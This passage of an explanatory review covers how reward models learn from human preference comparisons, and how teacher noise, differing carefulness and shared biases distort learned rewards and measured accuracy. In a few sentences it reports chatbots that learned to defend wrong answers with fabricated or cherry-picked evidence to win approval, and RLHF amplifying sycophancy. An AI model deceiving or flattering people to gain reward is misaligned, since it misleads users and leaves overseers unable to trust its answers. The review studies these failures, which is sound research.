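# Human teachers, their reliability and the accuracy of reward models

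## How a reward model is trained on human comparisons

A reward model takes an AI system's output, such as a summary or a chat reply, and returns a numerical score for how good it is. To build one, developers show people two outputs at a time, ask which is better, and train a neural network to score the chosen output higher than the other. The network's scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily define.

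"Teacher" here means anyone who judges outputs, whether a paper calls them an annotator, labeller, rater or crowdworker. A comparison, or pair, is the two outputs that a teacher sees side by side, and a label is one teacher's answer to one comparison. Human preference enters the procedure through these labels, along with the teachers' mistakes and tastes.

### From the teacher's screen to the loss

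In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks. Their teachers compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, taking three to five seconds to answer. A teacher could pick a clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The researchers stored each pair in a database with the teacher's choice. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and left out pairs that the teacher could not compare.

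Reward models for text are trained the same way. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained one to score summaries of Reddit posts. The teacher first read two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. Then the teacher compared them against the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. The training loss used only the post, the two summaries, and which of them the teacher preferred. The reward model was a language model with an extra layer that output a single number. It scored each summary together with the post, and the loss depended on the difference between the two scores.

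To learn from that difference one needs an assumption about how a teacher's choices relate to what the outputs are really worth. Write U(i) for the true value of output i, and Δ = U(i) − U(j) for the utility gap between two outputs. The usual assumption is

P(i preferred to j) = exp(βU(i)) / [exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where the second form comes from dividing top and bottom by exp(βU(i)). This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952; with the factor β in it, researchers speak of Boltzmann-rational choice. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply the choices follow the gap. At β = 0 the teacher tosses a coin, and as β grows without limit the teacher always picks the better output. Take a gap of 1. A teacher with β = 1 picks the better output 73% of the time, and a teacher with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues likened the scale to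 Elo ratings in chess. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the exchange rate: one point of reward-model score is worth about 174 Elo points.

Training runs the rule backwards. The true values are unknown, so the reward model's scores r take their place, β gets the value 1, and the developer searches for the scores that make the collected labels most probable. For a pair in which the teacher chose output w over output l, the loss is

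loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l)))) ]

and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the model already scores the chosen output one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that output one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The pull on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the teacher's choice, so a label that contradicts the current scores moves them more than a label that confirms them.

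Only differences between scores matter here, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. With one teacher, β can also be fixed at 1 without changing the predictions. The rule contains only the product βΔ, so a teacher with a higher β is indistinguishable from larger gaps between scores, and the learned scores are scaled by that teacher's β. When several teachers have different values of β, no single scale fits all of them.

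Later systems kept the same loss but changed the interface teachers used to compare replies. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model, choose between two replies at each turn, and mark how strong their preference was. They threw out the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked each teacher to rank between four and nine replies. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, which are strongly correlated because they all come from one person's ranking. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the comparisons into one pool, so they kept those from each ranking together during training.

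Once fitted, the reward model can score far more outputs than teachers could. A language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs with higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores only approximate the teachers' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation improved summaries as judged by their teachers, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until the scores were negatively correlated with the teachers' preferences. A simpler method skips reinforcement learning, samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

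### Two pictures of an unreliable teacher

The Boltzmann rule represents an unreliable teacher with a low β, and the teacher's mistakes fall mainly on pairs whose rewards are close. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows such a pair from the Reddit data, two summaries that received eleven votes each, alongside a pair on which the vote was unanimous.

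The other way to model teacher error is with a flip rate e, a fixed probability that the teacher picks the worse answer, however easy the pair. Christiano and colleagues similarly assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero even when the gap between the options is extreme. A random answer is wrong half the time, so their assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) also models label noise as a swap of the chosen and rejected replies.

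The pictures differ most at the extremes. The table gives the chance of a wrong label for three gaps, computed from the two definitions.

| Utility gap Δ | β = 1 | β = 3 | Flip rate e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (close pair) | 45% | 35% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 (easy pair) | 5% | 0.01% | 10% |

A teacher can have both faults. If the teacher first chooses by the Boltzmann rule and then flips the answer with probability e, the chance of a label for i is e + (1 − 2e) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses an equivalent formula and fits the constant to data. It also notes that Christiano and colleagues never explained where their 10% came from.

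*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, tests the faults separately to see the effect of each. One teacher follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and another always identifies the better answer but flips 10% of its labels. The two learning algorithms tested often performed poorly with either teacher. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) combines the faults. It gives each simulated user a β between 0.1 and 10 and a mistake rate between 0 and 0.2, ranges chosen so that most users err on 15% to 40% of pairs.

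Human data partly support both pictures. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers on their team agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. Difficulty clearly affects agreement, as expected under β. But the researchers still disagreed on about a fifth of the easiest comparisons, which could reflect a constant rate of slips or could mean that those comparisons were not very easy.

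A confusion matrix describes a teacher more fully than a flip rate does, because it gives the probability of each label for each true answer. For example, a teacher who favours the output on the left of the screen might label 95% of pairs correctly when the left output is better, but only 70% when the right one is. The matrix then has the rows 95/5 and 30/70, which no single flip rate can express. A flip rate is the special case in which the two error entries are equal. The matrix can also have an extra column for ties. A Boltzmann teacher has a confusion matrix only for a given pool of pairs, since the matrix changes with the number of close pairs.

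### Measured accuracy and true accuracy

Developers test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of training. Its measured accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the output that the teacher chose. Ouyang and colleagues split their teachers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by teachers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by teachers in the group left out.

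True accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks according to the intended preference. Computing it requires knowing the correct answer for each pair, and nobody has these answers for the helpfulness of a reply or the quality of a summary. Developers can only check the model against more human labels. Lee and colleagues give this as their reason for using simulated teachers, because the experimenter writes the teacher's reward function and can consult it.

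Measured accuracy can be higher or lower than true accuracy. Random errors in the held-out labels push it below true accuracy and limit how high it can go. Bai and colleagues found tentative evidence of this on about 320 test pairs, where their largest reward model agreed with researchers at Anthropic, their company, slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If the researchers' judgement is the target, the model was slightly closer to it than the labels it learned from.

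Errors that teachers share, by contrast, make a reward model look more accurate than it is. The same crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, although their instructions told them that lying is not helpful. A reward model that gives such replies high scores will do well on held-out labels from the same people and will still order those pairs wrongly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the group of people who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model fits their judgements. To narrow this gap when choosing between reward models, Stiennon and colleagues kept only the validation labels in which a teacher had expressed high confidence, with a threshold for each teacher that they expected to give 80% agreement with researchers. This standard is better informed but still human, and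 the researchers did not always agree with each other.

### Many teachers, one model

The loss above doesn't depend on which teacher gave each label, so a careless person's label counts as much as a careful person's. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, call this the single-teacher assumption, under which training treats all feedback as if it came from one person with a fixed noise level. They give the systems of Stiennon, Bai and Ouyang as examples, and add that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. The original papers support this range, though the figures in it do not all measure the same thing.

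| Source | Who compared labels | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | teachers and researchers, one subset | 77% ± 2% | 23% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | teachers and researchers, estimate for all training data | 73% ± 3% | 27% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers and researchers, same subset as the first row | 73% ± 4% | 27% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | training teachers with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5% | 27% |
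| Ouyang and colleagues | held-out teachers with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3% | 23% |
| Bai and colleagues | teachers and researchers | about 63% | 37% |

The InstructGPT figures compare teachers with each other, not with researchers. The 37% may also be somewhat high. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was poor because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

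Some disagreement is consistent with the assumption, because a single noisy teacher who answers the same question twice will sometimes give two answers. If every label is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, two labels for the same pair agree 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of the time, which is close to several of the rates in the table. The assumption does rule out some people being consistently better than others or wanting different things. The researchers did not believe their own teachers were all alike. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their weakest teachers, and Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to help them hire about 40 contractors. Neither group used its knowledge of individuals in the loss, and because each comparison usually had only one label, the data seldom showed where two teachers would have disagreed.

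These systems date from 2020 to 2022. Freedman and colleagues maintain that almost all deployed systems still make the assumption. Outsiders can hardly check this, because the technical reports for leading models give little or no detail about their preference data, as Shen and colleagues noted in 2024.

Teachers can differ in skill, care and values. Skill is the ability to tell which output is better, and Ouyang and colleagues generally told their teachers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. Care is the attention a teacher gives each comparison, even after many others. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each teacher a separate β and lists expertise, focus and intelligence as the things that vary, all of which are matters of skill or care. Roughly, low skill resembles a low β and carelessness resembles a flip rate,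 although a hurried teacher will also get more of the close pairs wrong.

A teacher with different values need not be making a mistake. Reliability means how closely the labels follow the preference that the reward model is meant to learn, and someone has to decide whose preference that is. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, so a teacher who departed from it was in error by definition. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, so it is hard to call their 37% an error rate. In the summarisation project, researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their disagreement on other pairs may therefore have come from oversight rather than settled taste, unless some of them were only giving way to a colleague.

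## How a teacher's errors change the learned reward

The effect of fitting unlike teachers' labels together is easy to calculate in an idealised case, where every pair has many labels and the reward model is flexible enough to match them. The average loss on a pair is then lowest when the model's predicted probability for output i equals p, the share of labels that favour i. Running the Bradley-Terry rule backwards gives

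learned gap = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

which statisticians call the log-odds of p. For a single Boltzmann teacher, the log-odds are simply βΔ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has a handy example of what a lower β does: halve it, and a pair that the teacher got right 90% of the time becomes one that the teacher gets right 75% of the time. The ratios between gaps survive this. They do not survive flips or a mixture of teachers.

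### Random flips

Suppose that a teacher would choose i with probability P, and that a fraction e of the labels then flip. Output i wins if the teacher chose it and the label did not flip, or if the teacher chose j and the label did, so

p = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

Subtracting one half from both sides turns this into p − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½). If e is below one half, p and P lie on the same side of one half, and the better output still gets most of the labels on each pair. At e = ½ the labels carry no information.

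The gaps shrink, though, and unevenly. The table gives the learned gap for a teacher with β = 1.

| True gap Δ | No flips | e = 0.1 | e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.18 | 0.84 |

If a teacher flips a fraction e of the labels, the learned reward multiplies small gaps between answers by about 1 − 2e. Large gaps cannot exceed log[(1 − e)/e] in the learned reward, because p, the probability that the teacher picks the better answer, cannot rise above 1 − e however obvious the answer is. With 10% flips, the learned gap for a true gap of 6 is only about 1.2 times as large as for a true gap of 3.

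The same formula applies to a teacher who favours the output on the left, as long as the better output appears equally often on each side. With the 5% and 30% error rates from the earlier example, the average flip rate is 17.5%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, for comparisons, the expected loss under asymmetric flips is equivalent to the expected loss under symmetric ones.

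Shen and colleagues tested the effect of flipped labels on four public preference datasets and four language models. With 30% of the training labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models held up, because a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the flips increased, as the formula implies, and the researchers concluded that the flips made the models less certain without reversing their choices. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with half of its labels replaced by arbitrary ones scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.532 and 0.452 for a model trained only on arbitrary labels.

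### Teachers with different values of β

Suppose two teachers share the same utility function and label equally many pairs, but one is careless (β = 0.2) and the other careful (β = 5). On a pair with a utility gap of 1, the careless teacher picks the better output 55.0% of the time and the careful teacher 99.3%, so the pooled rate is about 0.772. On a pair with a gap of 0.2, the rates are 51.0% and 73.1%, and the pooled rate is about 0.620. The log-odds of the pooled rates give learned gaps of 1.22 and 0.49. The first learned gap is only about 2.5 times the second, although the true gap is five times as large.

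This distortion exaggerates small gaps relative to large ones. When the true gap Δ is tiny, the learned gap is about Δ times the average β, which here is 2.6. When the true gap is wide, the careful teacher is almost always right, so widening it further barely changes that teacher's choices. The learned gap then grows almost entirely through the careless teacher's choices, by less than 0.2 per unit of true gap (about 0.15 at a gap of 2). A developer who estimated a single β from pairs with a gap of 1 would get 1.22, while pairs with a gap of 0.2 would give 2.46.

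The learned reward still ranks each pair correctly, so keeping the highest-scoring of N replies would lose little. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the reward differences, because it maximises an average over many prompts. For example, one change to a chatbot might improve every reply by 0.2, while another improves a quarter of the replies by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The true average gains are 0.20 and 0.25, so the second change is better. The average gains in learned reward are 0.49 and 0.30, so training would favour the first.

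### Why no single teacher fits the mixture

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the pooled labels from some mixtures of Bradley-Terry (Boltzmann) teachers don't match those of any single Bradley-Terry teacher, even an average one.

Their proof uses three outputs. For any single Bradley-Terry teacher, the product P(1 beats 2) × P(2 beats 3) × P(3 beats 1) equals the reverse product, P(2 beats 1) × P(3 beats 2) × P(1 beats 3), because the same exponentials appear in both. Averaging the probabilities of two teachers can break this equality. In their example, two equally common types of teacher value the outputs at 1, 2, 3 and at 1, 2, 4, which gives products of 0.0478 and 0.0491. The difference is small, but any difference shows that no single Bradley-Terry teacher could produce the averaged probabilities.

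The proposition says only that such a mixture exists, not that every mixture has this property. It needs at least three outputs, since one gap can always match one choice rate. Freedman and colleagues cite it in a stronger form, as proof that a single Boltzmann model cannot represent a mixture of Boltzmann models. The types in the example also differ in what they value, but since β only rescales a teacher's utilities, the same test works for teachers who differ only in care. For the teachers with β = 0.2 and β = 5 and outputs worth 0, 1 and 2, the products are 0.119 and 0.042. The learned gaps are also inconsistent. The two neighbouring pairs have gaps of 1.22 each, or 2.43 together before rounding, while direct comparisons of the best and worst outputs imply 1.38. No three scores satisfy both, so the fit has to compromise.

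The compromise depends on which pairs the developer collected. Shirali and colleagues work mainly with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they say that similar insights hold for RLHF. They show that, with unlimited data, the fitted model ranks each output by the probability that a random teacher prefers it to a random alternative. If all teachers share one utility function and see the same mix of pairs, that probability rises with true value, so the ranking is still correct.

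If the teachers want different things, even the ranking of responses can easily change while their preferences stay the same. In one example, two equally common types of teacher value three responses at 6, 1, 4 and at 3, 9, 4. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% swaps the first two responses in the ranking. If all three are sampled equally, halving everyone's β also swaps them.

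Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from labels that carry no information about who gave them, however many labels there are. In one argument, they start with any group of teachers, multiply all of their utilities by a large number, and then add indifferent people until the average reward returns to its original value. Almost every label now comes from someone choosing at random, so the data would look nearly the same whatever the original group's ranking was.

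One experiment with a language model simulated three types of teacher, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on one random type's label per pair ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average reward. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. Part of that gain may come from using more answers for each label.

### Who labels what

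So far we have assumed that every teacher sees the same mix of pairs. In practice a platform may send medical questions to one group and creative writing to another, or let people pick their own topics. The learned reward for each topic is then scaled by the β of the teachers who labeled it. If the careful teacher above labels everything about writing and the careless one everything about medicine, a gap of 1 becomes 5 on writing and 0.2 on medicine. The model still orders every pair within a topic correctly. But an improvement in writing now raises the learned reward 25 times as much as an equal improvement in medicine, so reinforcement learning will favor writing whenever the two compete.

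The reward model can also rank replies in the wrong order if the careless labels are concentrated on one quality of the replies. Suppose factual accuracy is worth 1 and a pleasant tone 0.2, and the reward model adds the two together. If careless teachers label the pairs that differ in accuracy and careful teachers label the pairs that differ in tone, the model will learn 0.2 for accuracy and 1 for tone. Given an accurate but curt reply and a pleasant but false one, it scores the false one 0.8 higher, when the accurate one is really better by 0.8. No teacher in this example is biased, and more labels of the same kind would not correct the error. The developer could detect it by collecting comparisons of accurate, curt replies with pleasant, false ones.

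This can happen without any unusual assignment of work, because facts are hard to check and nearly everyone's β may therefore be lower on accuracy than on tone. According to the abstract of *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, unreliable feedback, including feedback affected by gaps in teachers' knowledge, leads reward models to put too much weight on length or agreement and too little on factual correctness. The paper proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry rule for how well each label is expected to reflect the teacher's true preference. In a setting where unreliable labels were likely, the adjusted models gave factuality more weight.

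You can't always tell from the labels alone that a topic's reward gaps have been squeezed. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that doubling all the gaps and halving every β fits the data equally well. If no teacher works on both topics and no pair spans them, each topic can be rescaled separately in this way. Small gaps with careful teachers then can't be told apart from large gaps with careless ones. *PEBS* (2026) describes a related problem with numerical ratings, where people use a scale of 0 to 100 differently and a pooled fit mixes up their habits with the quality of the replies.

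### Errors that more labels remove, and errors that they don't

Flips and Boltzmann noise are random errors. An error in one label does not predict an error in the next, so the errors average out over many labels. For a pair with a gap of 1 and a teacher pool with β = 1 and 30% flips, a single label is right 59% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels is right 97% of the time.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for training as a whole. Of its 300,000 simulated labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer, yet the results followed the same scaling trend with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory also predicts this trend for noisy labels, but only if there are more comparisons.

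A systematic error pushes many labels in the same direction. Suppose that all teachers like length as well as quality, and that one reply is 0.5 worse in quality than another but long enough to earn a bonus of 0.8. With β = 1, teachers choose the worse reply 57% of the time, so a single label is right 43% of the time and the majority of 101 labels is right only about 7% of the time. As the data grow, the reward model converges on quality plus the bonus for length. More careful teachers make this worse because they apply the mistaken standard more consistently. At β = 5, they choose the worse reply 82% of the time.

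There is decent evidence of such shared tastes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which a language model, told only to prefer the longer response, matched 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two chatbots, and 57.7% of those in PRISM, another preference dataset. Guessing would match about 50%. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the excess is not all error and the bias is hard to remove. The paper also reports that two ways of correcting for length reduced the overall accuracy of reward models and more than doubled their failures on prompts where teachers favour the longer response. It also describes chatbots that learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated or cherry-picked evidence, which raised human approval but barely changed correctness.

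The same logic applies to agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal case with unlimited data and a highly flexible model. In that case, whether training makes the chatbot agree with users more or less depends on the sign of one quantity, which the paper interprets as the teachers' systematic tendency to favour replies that endorse the user's stance. A teacher can have this tendency without sharing the user's belief, since a supportive reply may just feel nicer. The paper conjectures that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies.

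Reward models can exaggerate a bias as well as copy it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and found that preference models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. That figure doesn't measure how often people were wrong, because it uses their majority judgment as the standard. The paper's explanation is that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data.

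Checking whether teachers agree will not catch an error they share, whatever its cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may shift many teachers' judgements in the same direction. If so, quality control based on agreement would not correct the shift. The paper makes a case for an audit but does not yet measure the effect.

### How much a wrong model of people matters

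All of these distortions come from fitting labels with the wrong model of the person who gave them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the model can be before the reward becomes useless. They studied demonstrations, in which a system infers a person's goals from their actions, so their results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

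A theorem about tasks with continuous actions applies to any dataset and any assumed model of the human. However small the error allowed in that model, there is a possible human within that margin who would plausibly have produced the data but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The construction is contrived, because it changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset.

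Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the human model leads to only a small error in the learned reward, under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the human never likes an action less as its reward rises, and that the probability of what the human does responds to the reward with at least a minimum curvature c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the error in the human model, measured with a standard distance between probability distributions and averaged over the situations that the human meets, so a more accurate model guarantees a tighter bound. In simulations with short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators, small model errors led to small reward errors. The same happened in a lunar-landing game when the researchers started from a near-optimal player and moved their model step by step towards one that imitated ten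 real people. They warn that the assumption fails even in some simple navigation problems, and that relying on the bound there could hide a catastrophic error.

For comparisons, the constant c shows where a teacher's errors are likely to distort the learned reward. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss is P(1 − P), which is 0.20 at a reward gap of 1 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. The bound is therefore very loose on easy pairs, where the gap is large. A flip rate of 1% reduces a gap of 1 by about 2%, to 0.98, but it reduces a gap of 6 by 27%, to 4.4.

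Other work is less reassuring. Before Hong and colleagues, *Human irrationality* (2021) had found that wrongly assuming a Boltzmann human harmed reward inference far more than irrationality the system knew about. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identified every kind of modelling error that three standard models of behaviour can tolerate. The model of a perfectly optimal human tolerates none, while the Boltzmann model tolerates several, and which ones depends on how the error in the reward is measured. The paper still concludes that inferring rewards from behaviour can be highly sensitive to errors in the model, and that no realistic model will be free of them.

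Two papers extend the theory. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) directly analyzes learning from comparisons when the system can observe only part of the world's state. Its error analysis has separate terms for the limited number of labels and for errors in the system's estimate of that state. Adding labels alone reduces only the first term. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a human who is still learning the task. Its general guarantees assume something like Boltzmann rationality, which the paper describes as awkward because a perfectly Boltzmann learner would already have to know the rewards.

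### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Teachers' errors distort the test as well as the training. Let a reward model have true accuracy a, and let the test labels be wrong at rate e, independently of the model's mistakes. The model agrees with a label when both are right or when both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.9 and e = 0.25, the measured accuracy is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Even a perfect model would score only 0.75, the share of labels that are right. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a relationship of this kind for classifiers in general, assuming that label errors depend only on the true class.

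When two models are tested on the same labels, the more accurate one still scores higher, but the difference between their scores shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, where e is the teachers' error rate. At e = 0.25, a true lead of four points appears as two. If the models are tested on different labels, their order can reverse. A model with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.74 on labels from careful teachers with e = 0.1, while a better model, with a true accuracy of 0.90, scores 0.70 on labels with e = 0.25. Scores from different companies' own test sets are therefore hard to compare unless each company also publishes how reliable its teachers are.

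If e is known, one can run the formula backwards to estimate a model's true accuracy from its agreement with people. *TripScore* (2025) does this for travel plans, using a version with three possible answers. Its human judges agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. The model's 60.3% agreement with people then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 69%. The same method can be applied to InstructGPT, where an error rate of 16% would explain why the teachers agreed on 72.6% of pairs. If that is the rate, the reward model's 72.4% agreement with those teachers corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%, and its 69.6% agreement with people left out of training corresponds to about 79%.

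These corrections are accurate only if label errors are independent of the reward model's errors, but both tend to occur on close pairs. If the model's accuracy is still a = 0.9 and the overall label error rate is still e = 0.25, but the labels are wrong on 47.5% of the pairs that the model misorders and on 22.5% of the others, measured accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.745, although the model is no better.

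A bias that the model shares with its testers has a larger effect. If the labels are wrong on 80% of the pairs that the model misorders, and the overall error rate is still 25%, the model's measured accuracy is 0.81, above the supposed ceiling of 0.75. A competing model with a true accuracy of 0.95 and without that bias would score 0.725 on the same labels and rank below it.

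## Measured differences between groups of teachers

Developers who hire better teachers often change other things at the same time. They may rewrite the instructions, let teachers use a search engine, and test the new reward model on labels from the new teachers. Each of these changes can raise measured accuracy by itself.

Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 0.80, and the crowdworkers who label its test pairs get 25% of them wrong. By the formula in the previous section, its measured accuracy is 0.65. The developer then hires experts, who get 10% wrong, gives them a search engine, and trains a new model with a true accuracy of 0.85. On the experts' labels the new model scores 0.78, an apparent gain of 13 points. But the old model would have scored 0.74 on those labels, so nine of the 13 points come from more accurate test labels. The other four could come from the experts' skill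 or from the search engine. To find out which, the developer would have to give both groups the same pairs and the same tools, train a model on each group's labels, and test both models on labels from a third group, and none of the studies below does all of this.

### Testing on people left out of training

When Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on contractors left out of training, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, from 72.4% to 69.6%. The error bars in the paper are 95% confidence intervals, so if the two errors are independent, the true drop is probably between 1.8 and 3.8 points.

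The model size, the instructions and the source of the prompts stayed the same. The left-out people also belonged to the same team, with the same onboarding and a shared chat room for questions. The test therefore measures how much accuracy a reward model loses when it moves from some members of a trained team to others, and the loss would probably be larger with the general public. Overfitting may also explain part of the drop, since it would raise the 72.4% figure if some of the comparisons behind it were in the training data.

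The researchers hired a second set of people from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These people preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the training team did. This is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding, because the training team preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, and many kinds of teacher would notice a difference that large. The unscreened people also agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did. The screening test selected people for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs, which doesn't necessarily make them more likely to agree.

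Public datasets allow a rougher comparison between groups of teachers that have less in common. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets. Two of these datasets contain votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The models trained on them ranked first and second at predicting other Arena votes, with accuracies of 69.4% and 67.1%, but were in the bottom third on the average of seven benchmarks. Their training prompts also came from the same site as the test, so having the same population of voters explains only part of their lead in predicting Arena votes.

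A reward model trained on one dataset, mostly of labels about which reply was less harmful, matched only 41.9% of Arena votes, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. The dataset's teachers may have been careful, but they answered a different question from the one Arena visitors answer.

### Experts, crowdworkers and machines

There is little evidence comparing experts with crowdworkers, even though developers pay a lot for expertise. The MultiPref dataset, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, could help fill this gap. It has 5,323 prompts and labels from 227 workers, with two expert labels and two crowdworker labels for each pair of responses. One could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs, then test each on both sets of labels.

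*ResponseRank* treats agreement among the dataset's four labels for each pair as a sign that the preference is strong. A reward model trained with this signal scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench, a public test, than one trained with the standard loss. Having four labels per pair evidently helps, but the experiment gives no separate result for the experts.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) makes the stronger claim that existing reward models outperform non-expert raters in many cases and that only the best annotations can still improve them. It bases this on three earlier papers. If it is right, crowdworkers may add little to a good reward model, even in large numbers, unless the developer wants to know what ordinary people prefer.

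*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares human teachers with a language model of 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model relabelled pairs from HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. The researchers then trained one model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, each about ten times larger than the labelling model, and compared the two on a measure called Gold Reward Accuracy.

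| Labels used for training | Harmless | Helpful | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 66.2 | 66.4 | 64.4 | 65.67 |
| Small model's labels, all pairs | 67.4 | 66.8 | 65.9 | 66.70 |
| Small model's labels, most confident 30% | 72.3 | 70.1 | 67.7 | 70.03 |

The machine's one-point lead is small, and the small model could have gained it without understanding helpfulness better than a person does. It was trained on some of the human labels, and a model fitted to many noisy labels averages out some of their random errors, which makes its own labels more consistent. The larger gain in the last row was measured on different pairs, the confident 30%, which are probably easier. If the "gold" standard is another reward model, as the name suggests, it may share preferences with the machine it is used to grade.

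A larger group of teachers can also produce worse results. *PrefMoE*, a 2026 paper on learning to control simulated robots, kept the number of pairs fixed and increased the number of annotators from 10 to 100. Robots trained on conventional reward models then performed worse, which *PrefMoE* attributes to annotators applying different criteria. One of the conventional methods filters out corrupted labels, but it declined too, since a label that reflects another person's criteria isn't corrupt. The paper's own method, which sends different kinds of preference to different parts of the network, performed about the same with both pools. It roughly matched PrefMMT, the conventional method that declined most, with 10 annotators and clearly outperformed it with 100. Performance on the robot task is an indirect measure of a reward model, but the comparison holds the number of labels constant, which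 few studies of larger teacher pools do.

### The same people with better tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports its best-controlled experiment on what happens when the same annotators are given different information and tools. Liu and colleagues employed fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, to label three subsets of pairs chosen to have a similar mix of tasks. For the first subset, the annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies. For the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the task, the qualities a good reply should have, and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which required them to use a search engine to check facts and let them consult leading language models, though they had to make the final judgement themselves.

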